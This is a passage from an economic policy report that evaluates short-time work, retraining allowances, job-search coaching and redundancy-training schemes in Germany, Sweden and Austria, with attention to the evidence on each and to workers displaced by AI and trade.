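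Fitzenberger and colleagues opposed the extension to 2026 because they think most of these jobs are not coming back. They argue that Kurzarbeit keeps skilled people in firms that can't survive and away from firms that need them. They also point out that about 6 per cent of the firms that used it between 2009 and 2018 did so for the maximum time allowed, and that these firms kept losing staff after the subsidy ended, mostly to other employers. The other firms regained their lost employment within a year. They conclude that long use delays moves that would have happened anyway.

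This is weaker evidence than the 2012 study, because the firms that used the full period were probably in the most trouble to begin with. Their workers mostly left for other employers and were no more likely than others to become unemployed, which can also support short-time work. Many may have used the time on reduced pay to find a new job, which is what advance notice is supposed to achieve.

Supporters of the extension expect the work to return, or are unwilling to rule that out. In its draft, the government warned that without the extension, trained workers would become unemployed and firms would later have to recruit and train replacements. The DGB, Germany's trade union federation, argued that the longer limit lets firms plan and keep their know-how. The employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, called the decision understandable in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer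 Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), but wanted firms to use the time more for training.

Fitzenberger and colleagues also argue that a shortage of skilled labour would help laid-off workers find new jobs quickly once the economy picks up. That may be true, but the new jobs may not be as good, and workers at high-paying employers have the most to lose from a move. The case against long Kurzarbeit is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for a worker in a well-paid job, who may reasonably want to keep it as long as possible.

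### When AI has removed the job for good

German law does not let a firm use ordinary Kurzarbeit for a job it knows is gone for good. The employment agency's leaflet lists automation among the internal changes that can justify a claim, but only if economic developments drive the change and full-time work is likely to return in the foreseeable future. An insurer might qualify if its claims office has little to do for three months while it switches to a new system, but it would not if it no longer needed the claims handlers. An insurer cutting those jobs permanently can use a separate benefit that supports workers in a transfer company while they look for other employment.

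Employers often don't know whether a loss of work is temporary. Suppose a translation agency loses 40 per cent of its orders within a year. Its clients may be trying out AI translation and come back when they find mistakes, or they may never return. The employer and the works council both have a reason to call the loss temporary, because that brings in money and avoids layoffs. In 2025, firms that wanted to stay on short-time work beyond 12 months had to explain why their loss of work was still temporary, according to the local news site Regensburger Nachrichten. But an official at the employment agency has little basis for rejecting a plausible forecast.

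By the rough rule in the table above, if the translators think there is a 30 per cent chance that the orders will return, up to a year on half hours makes sense for them, but two years do not. In an ordinary recession, each month brings the recovery closer, but if AI software keeps improving, each month of waiting makes the old work less likely to come back.

Short-time work can still be useful in a firm that is changing rather than shrinking, if workers spend the spare hours preparing for a different job there. They would then avoid a costly move to another employer.

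### Training in the spare hours

In principle, reduced hours are a good time to train, because the worker has free time and the firm loses little output. Lock-in is also less of a problem than for an unemployed person on a course, because the worker already has a job.

Few firms use short-time work to train their staff. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5 per cent of German workers on Kurzarbeit and 10 per cent of firms using it used the time for vocational training, according to surveys that Fitzenberger and colleagues cite. Between early 2022 and mid-2024 the government refunded part of the social contributions of firms that combined Kurzarbeit with training, but still only a small share did so. One likely reason is that a firm expecting its orders to return does not want staff to be halfway through a course when that happens. A firm that expects to shrink has little reason to pay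 for skills its workers will use elsewhere.

France and Spain did more than Germany to link short-time work with training during the pandemic, and Spain also offered incentives to move from firms on the scheme to other employers. There is no reliable evidence yet on whether these measures worked. Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest that training could be required when firms use Kurzarbeit for more than about six months. This would discourage firms that only want the subsidy, but it could also put workers on courses chosen without good reason.

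Since April 2024 Germany has had a separate benefit, *Qualifizierungsgeld* (training allowance), for workers whose jobs are changing. It pays the same rates as Kurzarbeit, 60 or 67 per cent of the net pay a worker loses while training. At the 60 per cent rate, a worker who normally takes home €2,000 and spends half the week on a course receives €1,600 in total, and the employer can top this up. The firm does not have to be short of work to use the allowance, so it can retrain workers before any jobs disappear.

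The main conditions are in section 82a of the third book of Germany's Social Code:

- Structural change must create a training need for at least 20 per cent of the workforce, or 10 per cent in firms with fewer than 250 employees.
- The employer must have a works agreement or a collective agreement that covers the training. Firms with fewer than ten employees can make a written declaration instead.
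- The course must last more than 120 hours, and a certified provider must run it.
- The worker must have the prospect of a lasting job at the same firm.
- The employer pays for the course.

Because it requires an agreement, this scheme is one of the clearest examples of adjustment negotiated in advance. A German firm gets no allowance unless its workers train, whereas a French firm can meet its planning duty with an empty agreement. The agreement requirement also excludes many workers, because most German employees have no works council and their firms would need a collective agreement instead.

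The employer's share of the cost probably limits windfalls, but it may also limit take-up. A small firm has to find the money for the course, negotiate an agreement and manage without a worker for part of the week. The French Transco scheme required less of many employers and still attracted few of them. The 20 per cent threshold is another obstacle. If AI replaces the 30 people in a 500-person firm's translation department, they make up only 6 per cent of staff, and the firm does not qualify unless other departments also need retraining.

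It is too early to know whether the allowance raises earnings, because the first participants started in 2024 and measuring the full gain would take several years of pay records. Researchers might eventually use the 10 and 20 per cent thresholds for a regression discontinuity, but firms have some freedom to decide how many of their staff need training and could adjust the number to qualify. Researchers could instead compare firms just below and just above 250 employees, since headcount is harder to manipulate.

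Neither benefit helps much when a worker's firm has no other job to offer, because both assume the worker will stay with the same employer. In July 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill that would let employees try out a job at another firm for up to four weeks, or six in exceptional cases, without resigning from their current one. Knauth (2026), in *Arbeitswelt*, reports the labour ministry's example of a mechatronics engineer in an opencast coal mine whose job will disappear within two years and who spends four weeks at a solar and wind company. Such a trial could show both sides whether the move would work and what training it would need, but it cannot replace that training. An employer that is short of staff may also not want to lend people to a firm that hopes to keep them.

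## Job-search help that starts before the job ends

Workers who have received notice often have to look for their next job alone. In Sweden, most of them can get a personal coach while they are still in the old job. Employers and unions set up this help through collective agreements, and non-profit foundations called job security councils run it.

### How the Swedish councils work

The first council was set up in 1974, after white-collar workers had found the public job services inadequate. According to *Factsheet for measure SE-1974-43/2484* (Gustafsson, 2022), employers and employees have equal numbers of seats on the board, and member firms pay about 0.3 per cent of their wage bill, or $150 a year for a worker on $50,000. Because firms pay whether or not they are cutting jobs, money is available when one of them runs into trouble. Some councils also top up the pay of people whose new job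 pays less.

Andersson (2018), in *Early counselling of displaced workers*, estimates that these agreements cover about 60 per cent of the Swedish labour force. The one for blue-collar workers in private firms began in 2004 and covers about 900,000 people, whether or not they belong to a union. A fund called TSL administers it:

1. The employer and the union apply together for everyone in the layoff. If the firm is bankrupt, the union applies alone.
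2. They choose a coaching company from a list that TSL has approved.
3. Each worker decides whether to join. Those who do can have a coach for up to a year after the job ends.
4. The coach helps the worker identify their skills, write applications and practise for interviews. Some workers also take a short course, for example to get a forklift licence.

Coaching can start as soon as the worker receives notice, and more than 85 per cent of the participants in Andersson's sample started before their last day. The coach has no say over unemployment benefit. Advisers in public employment offices usually both help people search and check that they are searching, so it is hard to tell whether the help or the pressure works.

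The help is modest. In a 2013 survey by TSL, the typical worker met the coach three times. For most of 2006–2012, TSL paid the coaching company a fixed SEK 22,000 (about $2,500) per worker. Employers also decide whether people can attend coaching meetings during working hours, which is easier to arrange for an electrician who can leave an hour early than for someone on an assembly line.

### Why a placement rate is not an effect

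The councils report good results. TRR, the council for white-collar workers in private firms, reported in 2019 that nine out of ten active jobseekers had found a job, started a course or become self-employed within seven months. It also reported that 68 per cent of its clients earned at least as much as before.

Such figures depend heavily on whom the council counts. Kammarkollegiet, the government agency that now registers the councils, published data that allow a rough check in *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet* (February 2026). Of the 9,171 people who started getting help in the second quarter of 2023, 67 per cent had moved to a job, a course or their own business when the council closed or reviewed their case. Excluding people who were still getting help or whom the councils could not or did not follow up raises the figure to 94 per cent.

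Even a carefully counted rate doesn't show how much the coaching helped, because many clients would have found work without it. If 90 out of 100 clients find a job and 85 would have done so alone, the coaching helped five people find work. Kammarkollegiet found that people were most likely to leave the programme in its first two weeks, and suggests that some of them never needed it. Measuring the effect requires a comparable group without the programme. *Evaluating active labour market policies using randomised control trials* (Vikström, 2026) describes randomised trials as the most respected way to create one.

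### Andersson's study

Andersson found such a group by using TSL's rule that workers qualify only if they have been with one or more member firms for at least twelve months in a row. This allowed a regression discontinuity at the twelve-month mark.

The data cover blue-collar workers who received notice between 2006 and 2012 in layoffs of at least five people. The main estimates use the 2,449 workers, out of 68,661 in the full sample, who were within three months of the cut-off. Andersson left out workers who appeared to have served between 365 and 395 days, because the records give only the month a job started and some of these workers had served less than a year.

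Some people below the cut-off got coaching and some above it did not. Passing twelve months raised the share with a coach by 35 percentage points, so Andersson scaled up the differences between the two groups to estimate the effect on people who got coaching because of the rule. The scaling also increases the uncertainty. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

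| Outcome | Estimated effect of coaching | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming unemployed | +7 points | −22 to +37 points |
| Time unemployed | +22 days | −51 to +96 days |
| Monthly pay in the next job | +SEK 1,600 | −7,600 to +10,800 |
| Total income in the second year after notice | +SEK 47,000 | −26,000 to +121,000 |
| Chance that the next job lasts at least 12 months | +35 points | +1 to +69 points |
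| Chance that the next job lasts at least 18 months | +43 points | +13 to +72 points |

The study found no detectable effect on unemployment or income, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Coaching that costs $2,500 pays for itself if it gets someone into a $40,000 job about 23 days sooner. The results are consistent with a gain of twice that many days and with a loss of three months. They don't support the councils' published rates, but they don't show that the coaching is a waste of money either.

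The clearest result is that the next job lasted longer. Coaches may have helped people find better jobs rather than find jobs faster, since TSL judged the coaching companies partly on client satisfaction. But an effect of 43 points is implausibly large for about three meetings. It came entirely from workers under 25, and it shrank when Andersson compared people further from the cut-off. People just above the cut-off also seem to have received 12 or 53 more days of notice, depending on how Andersson estimated the notice date. Andersson found no effect on later jobs at 24 months of service, where access to coaching does not change, which is somewhat reassuring.

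Coaching also seems to have kept people out of education. Participants were 21 percentage points less likely to be studying in the second year after their job ended, and 31 points less likely in the third. A 24-year-old may benefit less from a steadier job now than from a degree.

### Whom the result describes

The people near the cut-off had held their jobs for about a year. Their average age was 32, compared with 39 in the full sample, and they had looked for work recently. Unlike the long-serving workers in most studies of earnings losses, they had little seniority or firm-specific skill to lose. Andersson thinks coaching may do more for long-serving workers, who may need more help to find a job and may also get more of it.

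The timing also limits the result. Most of the sample received notice during the financial crisis, and the twelve-month rule clearly changed who got a coach only for those laid off in 2008 and 2009. Coaching companies were overloaded then, and there were few vacancies. The study also leaves out the 61 per cent of TSL's clients who came from smaller layoffs, where the help may have worked better.

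Other research on job-search help is more encouraging. According to Andersson's summary, a French reform that gave unemployed people more individual counselling, without stricter monitoring, helped them leave unemployment sooner and find longer-lasting jobs. Danish experiments with frequent individual meetings also increased employment. Neither the Swedish results nor an earlier Austrian study suggests that counselling works better the sooner it starts, at least within the first year. The best argument for starting before the last day is still the finding that people search more successfully while employed, which supports advance notice as much as coaching.

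### German transfer companies

In Germany, a social plan can move workers into a transfer company (*Transfergesellschaft*) when their jobs are permanently cut. The worker signs an agreement that ends the old contract and starts one of up to a year with the transfer company, which exists only to help its staff find other work. The worker normally has no duties beyond advice sessions, applications, courses and trial jobs. The employment agency pays a special short-time benefit at the same rates as Kurzarbeit, and employers often top it up.

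Moving to a transfer company usually means giving up some or all of the notice period. Suppose a worker with twenty years' service takes home €2,000 a month and is entitled to seven months' notice. Working through the notice and then claiming unemployment benefit at 60 per cent would bring in €20,000 over a year. A transfer company paying 80 per cent would bring in €19,200, but the worker would still have their full entitlement to unemployment benefit at the end. For someone with only four weeks' notice, the transfer company would be the better deal from the start.

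The employer gets people off its payroll sooner and avoids lawsuits, because workers who join usually give up the right to challenge their dismissal. The arrangement also risks delaying workers' return to employment, an effect known as lock-in, because people with a year's income ahead of them may search less urgently and recruiters may see time in a transfer company as unemployment.

There is little evidence that transfer companies get people back to work faster. The government-commissioned review of Germany's Hartz labour market reforms in the mid-2000s compared transfer company members with similar people who had gone straight into unemployment, and found no clear advantage in getting work. The comparison is old and cannot fully account for differences between firms that do and don't fund a transfer company.

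Andersson summarises studies of similar schemes elsewhere, which give mixed results. Dutch social plans that combined job-search help before the last day with a lump sum made people less likely to become unemployed, but lengthened unemployment overall and lowered later pay. The researcher thought the early help kept people out of unemployment and the lump sum caused the other two effects. The comparison group came from bankrupt firms, though, and may have differed in other ways. In Spain, clients of one large outplacement agency (a company employers hire to help laid-off staff) were unemployed for longer but earned more afterwards. That study matched a small number of clients to similar people, so differences in motivation could explain part of the result.

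### Moving people to another post or employer

A worker who moves to another post in the same firm keeps the employer's pay premium and perhaps some of the value of being well matched with that employer. Losing both accounts for about half of the long-term earnings loss in the Washington figures used earlier. Redeployment could therefore help more than coaching, but only if the firm has suitable vacancies.

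Large Japanese companies get round this limit by sending people to other employers, often subsidiaries or suppliers. In a secondment, or *shukkō*, the worker keeps a contract with the original company, which may make up any difference in pay. In a *tenseki*, the contract moves to the new employer, and the worker has to agree. From the 1970s, steelmakers and shipbuilders used both to shrink with few layoffs. During the pandemic, airlines lent staff to call centres and shops, and from 2021 the government subsidised both the sending and the receiving firms.

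A secondment can last much longer than the four-week trial that Germany is planning, and it lets the worker avoid a spell without pay. But the research on secondments is mostly descriptive and does not show what seconded workers would have earned otherwise. Some never return, so a secondment can end in a permanent move to a worse job. Secondments work best in large corporate groups, where a parent company can press a supplier to take its staff. The supplier may then not hire somebody else, a form of crowding out.

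Nokia's Bridge programme of 2011 to 2013 is the best-known case of a company planning such moves for itself. Nokia was abandoning its own smartphone software and cutting about 18,000 jobs in 13 countries. Closing a factory in Bochum in 2008 had led to protests and boycott calls in Germany, and managers wanted to avoid a repeat. Nokia offered to help employees find another job at the company or elsewhere, train for a new occupation, start a business, or pursue a plan of their own, such as volunteering. It also offered grants to those starting businesses.

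Sandra Sucher and Shalene Gupta of Harvard Business School put the cost at €50 million, or about €2,800 a person, close to what TSL paid for a coach. They report that 60 per cent of those affected knew their next step on the day their job ended, and participants founded about 1,000 businesses.

A "next step" could be a course or a business with no income yet, so the 60 per cent is not an employment rate. There was no comparison group, and many participants were engineers with skills that other companies wanted, so they might have done well anyway. There are also no published figures on what participants earned a few years later. The programme shows that a company can organise this kind of help on a large scale for little money, but it is unclear how much difference the help made.

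### Sweden's 2022 reform

Sweden extended its system in October 2022 as part of a bargain between employers, unions and the state. Employers gained more freedom to choose whom to dismiss in a layoff, where by default the last person hired is dismissed first. In return, workers gained wider access to coaching and a new study grant.

Before the reform, the councils mainly helped permanent staff at firms with a collective agreement. A public body now offers basic support to people at other firms, and workers can qualify when a temporary contract ends or they lose a job through illness. People who still have a job can also get career advice.

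Kammarkollegiet reports that about 111,000 people started getting help with a job loss between October 2022 and September 2025, and that about 21,000 people in work got career advice. People being made redundant typically started 60 to 80 days before their last day, and about half of those who started by the end of 2024 never became unemployed. People on temporary contracts make up about 14 per cent of employees but only 3 to 7 per cent of those getting help, and they typically start around their last day. As with the older placement rates, these figures have no comparison group.

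The study grant, *omställningsstudiestöd*, replaces 80 per cent of pay up to a ceiling, and some collective agreements add more. It is open to people aged 27 to 63 who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years and 12 of the past 24 months, according to Kollega's *Fler får studiestöd för att skola om sig* (2026). For people under 40, the course can last at most 80 weeks. Workers don't need to have received notice, so someone who expects their occupation to shrink can retrain while still employed. Applicants must show that the course will strengthen their position in the labour market.

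Take-up was slow at first. By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied, and the student aid agency, CSN, had approved 23 per cent of those whose cases it had decided, according to its *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025). Many early applicants were ineligible, and later the money ran out or decisions took too long. The approval rate reached 63 per cent in 2026, but CSN still expects to pay out only SEK 3.5 billion of the 7.3 billion budgeted. Martin Wästfelt, chief negotiator of the white-collar union Unionen, which publishes Kollega, thinks more people should use the grant because of AI. Wästfelt doesn't blame the rules, but says universities offer too few courses that suit people with jobs.

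Before the first results, economists writing for the research institute SNS had warned that the grant would miss the people whom economic change hurts most. Fredriksson and Seim (2024), in *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet*, tested this with data on the first two rounds of applications. They looked at people aged 30 to 55 with steady earnings, about 0.4 per cent of whom had applied. People in the occupations most exposed to AI were 0.7 percentage points less likely to apply than those in the least exposed. The exposure ranking comes from a 2018 study of patents, so it may miss some jobs that today's language models threaten.

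The approval process widened the gap. Among applicants, an extra year of education raised the chance of approval by 2.6 percentage points, while a 5-point higher risk of unemployment lowered it by 12 points. Better-educated people applied earlier, when there was still money left. A written opinion from a job security council raised the chance of approval by almost 70 points, and people at high risk of unemployment were less likely to have one.

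### Did the grant lead more people to study?

Fredriksson and Seim argue that the grant mostly paid for courses people would have taken anyway. After the courses began, the share of people with earnings from work fell about as much among rejected applicants as among successful ones, which suggests that both groups left work to study. If so, almost all of the money went to people who would have studied without it.

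CSN's survey is more encouraging. A third of 2023 grant recipients said they would not, or probably would not, have studied without the grant. It cost about SEK 111,000 per student that year, so by this measure the state paid around SEK 340,000 for each additional student, before savings on ordinary student aid. Respondents may have overstated how much the grant mattered.

The slow decisions complicate the comparison with rejected applicants, because some of them may have started a course in the hope of getting the grant, in which case it influenced them too. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, argues that a fair evaluation will be possible only once applicants get decisions before their courses start, which Hjortsberg expected from 2025. The earnings data in Fredriksson and Seim's study cover at most a year after application, so nobody yet knows whether the courses raise pay.

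Fredriksson and Seim suggest limiting the grant to people who have received notice. This would direct the money to workers who clearly need it and probably reduce the windfall. But it would exclude a translator or bookkeeper who sees demand for their work falling and wants to leave early, a move few other schemes support. Fredriksson and Seim also mention paying more to people with a greater need to retrain. This would keep the grant open to people who leave early, but officials would have to judge which occupations are at risk.

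## Retraining paid for by a closure agreement

A few meetings with a coach may be enough for someone whose skills other local employers want, but a steelworker in a town that depends on one steel group may need a new occupation. Few people can afford to spend a year or more learning one without pay. In 1987 Austria's steel firms and their works council agreed to share the cost of such training with the state, the trainees and the workers who kept their jobs.

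### How the Austrian Steel Foundation came about

Austria nationalised its steel industry after the Second World War, partly to stop the Soviet army from seizing it. For decades the firms avoided layoffs. When they had too many staff, they stopped hiring and waited for people to leave, and from 1983 they also offered early retirement. As losses mounted, new managers began a reorganisation in 1986, and the industry's workforce shrank by 23 per cent in two years. Layoffs needed the works council's approval, so managers had to offer it something in return.

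They agreed to set up the Steel Foundation, a training centre whose board had three managers and three works council members. Twelve firms joined at the start, and 58 had taken part by 1998. It outlasted the crisis, as voestalpine's *Steel Foundation celebrates 25 years of success* records. Its money came from an unusual mix of sources, according to Winter-Ebmer (2001), in *Evaluating an Innovative Redundancy-Retraining Project*:

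- Workers who kept their jobs gave up 0.75 per cent of their gross pay. The metal industry's pay deal that year was a rise of 1.75 per cent, and theirs was 1.0 per cent. Few people joined the Foundation at first, so it built up reserves and the levy fell to 0.25 per cent in November 1989.
- The firms added 50 per cent to the workers' levy. This cost them little, because a lower wage bill saved them about as much in social security contributions. They also gave $710,000 at the start, a yearly allowance, workshops and trainers.
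- Trainees deposited half of their severance pay, up to $7,100, and the Foundation kept the interest.
- The state let trainees draw unemployment benefit for three years, later four, when other jobseekers could normally get at most one. Local government also contributed.

The trainees' share was mostly symbolic. Over 18 months, someone who deposited $7,100 would lose about $530 in interest at 5 per cent but receive about $3,700 from a monthly stipend of $207.

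Winter-Ebmer interprets the levy as a bargain in which the union accepted lower wages in return for job security, including for the people in the Foundation. Managers wanted to shrink the firms without strikes. In 1993 they had the stipend doubled so that experienced, highly paid staff would also volunteer to leave. Some union officials complained that the Foundation made cutting jobs too easy.

### What a trainee did

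Workers could enter the Foundation after agreeing to end their old contracts. The programme was full-time, at 38.5 hours a week, and the Foundation could expel people who broke its rules.

For the first six weeks, trainees met in groups of 10 to 15 with a professional trainer, usually a psychologist or counsellor. They took aptitude tests, reviewed their careers and looked at which occupations were hiring. Each then presented a detailed plan to the group and to officials from the employment office. The Foundation's managers could change a plan if they thought it would not lead to a job, and the final version was binding.

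About half the trainees then learned an occupation, mostly a technical one, and 29 per cent went to school or university. Another 17 per cent left early or went straight to looking for work. About 3 per cent tried to start a business, and 44 of the 108 business projects begun by 1998 succeeded. Training could last three or four years. Afterwards the Foundation helped trainees look for work for up to four months, including with practice interviews on video. Anyone still without a job then had to choose a new goal or leave. The average stay was about 18 months.

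### What the trainees gained

The Foundation's usual measure of success was the share of trainees who found a job directly after leaving. That share was 72 per cent, but it has the same weakness as the Swedish councils' placement rates.

Winter-Ebmer compared 2,098 people who trained in the programme between 1987 and 1998 with 15,293 who left the same group of firms and became unemployed but did not join it. Both groups had worked in the steel firms for nearly eight years on average. After adjusting for differences such as age, education and occupation, Winter-Ebmer found that the trainees worked 45 more days a year over the five years after the programme. Their monthly pay also grew by 5 percentage points more relative to their old steel wage, which is $2,500 a year for a worker who had earned $50,000 a year.

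Winter-Ebmer used instrumental variables to deal with differences between joiners and others that official records miss. This method relies on something that affects whether people join but has no other influence on their later work, in this case the firm they came from. Most trainees had heard about the Foundation from colleagues or shop stewards, and shop stewards at some firms supported it more than those at others, so a worker's chance of joining depended partly on their firm.

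Suppose 20 per cent of laid-off workers join at one firm and 10 per cent at another, and the average worker laid off by the first firm later works 7.5 more days a year. If the firms are otherwise alike, dividing the 7.5 days by the extra 10 per cent who joined gives a gain of 75 days for each of them. Andersson scaled up a difference in the same way for Swedish coaching. Winter-Ebmer did a more elaborate version twice, first using which firm had laid the worker off, then using the share of that firm's laid-off workers who had joined the year before. The estimated gains were 80 and 74 days of work a year, and 6.5 and 7 points of pay growth, respectively.

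| Year after the programme | Extra days worked, simple comparison | Extra days, using the firm | Extra days, using the previous year's joiners | Extra pay growth, simple comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 86 | 46 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 52 | 99 | 96 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 55 | 108 | 97 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 43 | 91 | 98 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 26 | 78 | 98 | 5.7 |

The pay advantage lasted for all five years. In the simple comparison, the advantage in days worked halved between the third and fifth years, as more of the other workers found jobs. The instrumental estimates declined less but are much less precise.

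The gains also differed by age. Among workers over 36, trainees worked 41 more days a year in the simple comparison and 54 to 82 more in the instrumental-variable estimates, but their pay grew no faster than other workers'. Trainees under 22 had pay growth at least 12 percentage points higher, but the instrumental-variable estimates showed no increase in days worked. The records show monthly rather than hourly pay, so some of this pay gain may come from longer hours. Older workers had the most to gain in employment but were less likely to join. A man of 45 was 8 percentage points less likely to join than a man of 31, a large gap when only 12 per cent of eligible workers joined.

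### Reasons for doubt

Surprisingly few people joined, given how well it paid. Winter-Ebmer suggests that some disliked the psychological assessment or the full-time timetable, and that others were unwilling to give up pay now for gains years later. Trainees were 31 on average, against 36 in the comparison group, and had earned about 7 per cent more. If they were also more motivated, the simple comparison overstates the effect of training. But local unemployment was only about 5 per cent, so confident workers may have skipped the Foundation and found jobs themselves, in which case the comparison understates the effect. The instrumental estimates are higher than the simple comparison, which suggests that on balance the weaker candidates joined.

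The instrumental estimates may be too high. They assume that the steel firm someone worked for affected their later pay and employment only through training. Winter-Ebmer defends this on the grounds that most of the firms grew out of one large enterprise. But a firm whose shop stewards promoted the Foundation may also have helped its laid-off workers in other ways, or been in a town with more jobs, and the estimates would include the effects of those advantages. People who joined from firms where little information was available also probably expected to gain more than most, which would raise the estimates further. The estimates could instead be too low if shop stewards promoted the Foundation hardest in the towns with the fewest jobs.

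Winter-Ebmer left workers who went straight from the steel firms into another job out of the comparison group, arguing that a labour market programme should be judged against the experience of unemployed people. But some trainees would presumably have found work at once without the Foundation, so comparing them only with people who became unemployed probably overstates the gain. The pay estimates also leave out the highest earners, whose exact pay the records don't show. Among the remaining workers, those who had earned more gained little from training, so the average pay gain for all trainees was probably below 5 points.

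The most serious omission is lock-in, the work trainees miss during training. Winter-Ebmer starts counting in the calendar year after a trainee leaves the Foundation, so the estimates exclude this period. Unemployed steelworkers drew benefit for about five months on average, so 18 months in the Foundation kept a trainee out of work for about 13 months longer. In their first year after unemployment, people in the comparison group worked about 55 per cent of days. At that rate, the average trainee missed about 215 days of work. Making that up would take almost five years at 45 extra days of work a year, and about three years at 75.

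Starting the measurement late also gives trainees a head start, because they had months of preparation while some of the comparison group were still looking for work. Winter-Ebmer tested this by giving the comparison group an extra year, and the results changed little.

These problems make 45 days a safer figure than 75, and it covers only the years after training. Averaged over all eligible laid-off workers, the effect was about five days a year each.

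### Did it pay for itself?

Winter-Ebmer's cost-benefit calculation includes the pay trainees lost while in the Foundation. It uses the simple comparison, which gives the lower estimates, and discounts future gains by 4 per cent a year.

| Costs and benefits | Millions of 1998 dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost to the steel firms | 25.1 |
| Cost to the workers who stayed | 9.0 |
| Cost to the trainees, mainly lost pay | 11.0 |
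| Cost to the public, including longer unemployment benefit | 21.8 |
| **Total cost** | **66.9** |
| Higher pay, lasting 10 to 30 years | 23.9 to 41.9 |
| More days in work, lasting 10 years | 51.0 |
| **Total benefit** | **74.9 to 92.9** |

The benefits exceed the costs by between 12 and 39 per cent, but the data cover only the first five years of gains. Winter-Ebmer says five years of gains alone would come close to covering the costs, but this seems to require the higher, instrumental estimates. With the lower estimates in the table, five years of gains come to about $41 million, or three fifths of the total cost. Whether the programme paid for itself therefore depends on gains after the fifth year, which nobody had observed. The assumption of 45 extra days for ten years is also generous, since the simple estimate had already fallen to 26 days in the fifth year.

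The public finances did better. Winter-Ebmer estimated that the scheme raised tax and social contributions by $51.5 million and cut unemployment benefits by $16.9 million, compared with the $21.8 million of public money spent on it. The tax figure assumes that the pay gain lasts 30 years, and the margin for error is wide.

The Foundation was a cheap way for the firms to secure labor peace. They contributed the equivalent of $1,443 for each of the 17,391 workers who became unemployed after losing their jobs at these firms between 1988 and 1998.

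The total cost was about $32,000 per trainee, more than ten times what the Swedish councils paid for a coach. If everyone eligible had joined, the bill would have been about eight times as large, and a levy of 0.25 per cent would have fallen far short of the workers' share.

*Coping with a structural crisis* (Winter-Ebmer, 2006), the published version of the study, credits the programme's success to joint financing, which gave everyone involved an incentive to make it work, and to the mix of counselling, job-search help and training that led to recognised certificates. It also warns that the results may not apply to other programmes. The study compared people who had the whole package with people who had none of it, so it can't separate the effect of the training from that of the six weeks of orientation or the help with finding a job.

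### A shipyard and an iron mine in Sweden

In the 1980s Sweden also gave workers laid off in two large cuts more labour market help than other laid-off Swedes could get. LKAB, which mines iron ore in the far north, cut its workforce in 1983. The shipyard at Uddevalla, on the west coast, closed in 1985. The state had taken it over in 1969, mainly to protect jobs.

Ohlsson and Storrie (2012), in *Long-term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden*, used national registers to follow the former shipyard workers and miners until 1999. Both groups had higher employment and earnings, and no more unemployment, than a large sample of people who lost their jobs when other workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988 and who received no extra help. The follow-up was much longer than in the Austrian study, and the results suggest that intensive help can still make a difference 14 or 16 years after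 a job loss.

The comparison group had also lost their jobs, so the result does not mean that the shipyard workers and miners escaped a loss. Eliason and Storrie (2006), in *Lasting or latent scars?*, followed a similar group, Swedes who lost their jobs in workplace closures in 1987, and found lower earnings and a worse position in the labour market, not just at first. The Uddevalla and LKAB workers did better than people like these, but may still have earned less than if they had kept their jobs.

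The dates of the layoffs complicate the comparison. The shipyard workers and miners had several more years to settle into new jobs before Sweden's deep recession of the early 1990s than workers laid off in 1987 or 1988. Under Sweden's last-in, first-out rule, the more recently hired workers were more exposed to being laid off again. This would make the extra help look more effective than it was. Location probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since a mining district in the far north has fewer other employers than most places where workplaces closed.

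Higher earnings do not by themselves show that the help was worth its cost. On the Austrian figures, help that costs $32,000 a person and raises pay by $2,500 a year takes about 13 years to pay for itself, even without discounting. It pays off much sooner if it also gets people into work who would otherwise have had none.

The Swedish state has since left most of this work to employers and unions. Ouraich, Hansson and colleagues (2021), in *Statens roll vid friställningar och nedläggningar*, a report for the government's growth policy agency, think it should stay that way. They argue that support should go directly to people who struggle after a layoff, more than to municipalities, industries or firms. Of about 153,000 people laid off in large closures and cutbacks between 2007 and 2010, 88 per cent had a new job within a year, and 3 per cent had not found one after five years.

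With those rates, a training programme has little room to raise the number of people who find work. It has more room to improve pay, especially for manufacturing workers and people in small regions, who had the largest income losses in the study by Ouraich and colleagues. People in big cities seemed to recover their losses within a few years, but this was much harder in small regions.

### When there is little work to train for

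Workers can suffer severe losses when a whole industry collapses, as British coal did. Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022), in *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal*, estimated that miners' earnings fell by 80 to 90 per cent in the first year after they lost their jobs, and were still well below normal 15 years later. *The Cost of Climate Change Policy*, a FREE Policy Briefs summary of the research, says that these estimates compared miners with similar manual workers in manufacturing, and that miners who found other jobs took a 40 per cent pay cut.

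These two figures imply that a year later the miners were doing only about a sixth to a third as much work as the comparison group. Most of their loss came from having no job. Suppose a miner worked a quarter of the year at 60 per cent of the old wage, and a programme added 45 days of work, as the Austrian one did. The miner's earnings would rise from 15 per cent of their old level to about 22 per cent, a real improvement that would still leave most of the loss in place.

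Rud and colleagues measured the cost of losing a job and did not evaluate any help the miners received, so their study does not show that retraining failed. It does show how much harder it is for retraining to succeed in an area that has lost its main source of work. The Austrian trainees finished their courses where unemployment was about 5 per cent, and the Uddevalla workers had several years of a strong Swedish labour market before the recession. In both cases, one industry in a limited area shed workers while most other employers were still hiring.

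Keeping people in their old jobs is the main alternative to retraining where there are few other employers. *Off the Waterfront* (2015), a study of how containers changed dock work, found that job guarantees protected dockworkers' employment until the guarantees ended in 1989. It also found that the dockworkers did no worse afterwards than similar unskilled workers. But the guarantees cost the industry a significant amount.

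A foundation like the Austrian one also needs an employer that survives. If a plant closes and its owner goes bankrupt, no firm is left to provide workshops and trainers, and no workforce is left to pay a levy. Even if the firm survives, the levy raises less as more people leave. Winter-Ebmer thinks a similar scheme would also need a local government able to pay for long programmes and a wide choice of training places nearby. The Austrian trainees could choose from vocational schools, universities and the steel firms' own apprentice workshops.

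## Public retraining after certification: Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US government paid for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), so unlike the Austrian Steel Foundation, it did not depend on an employer that survived the layoffs. TAA is a useful contrast with the schemes described so far because employers and unions did not negotiate its terms, and it usually helped workers only after they had lost their jobs to trade.

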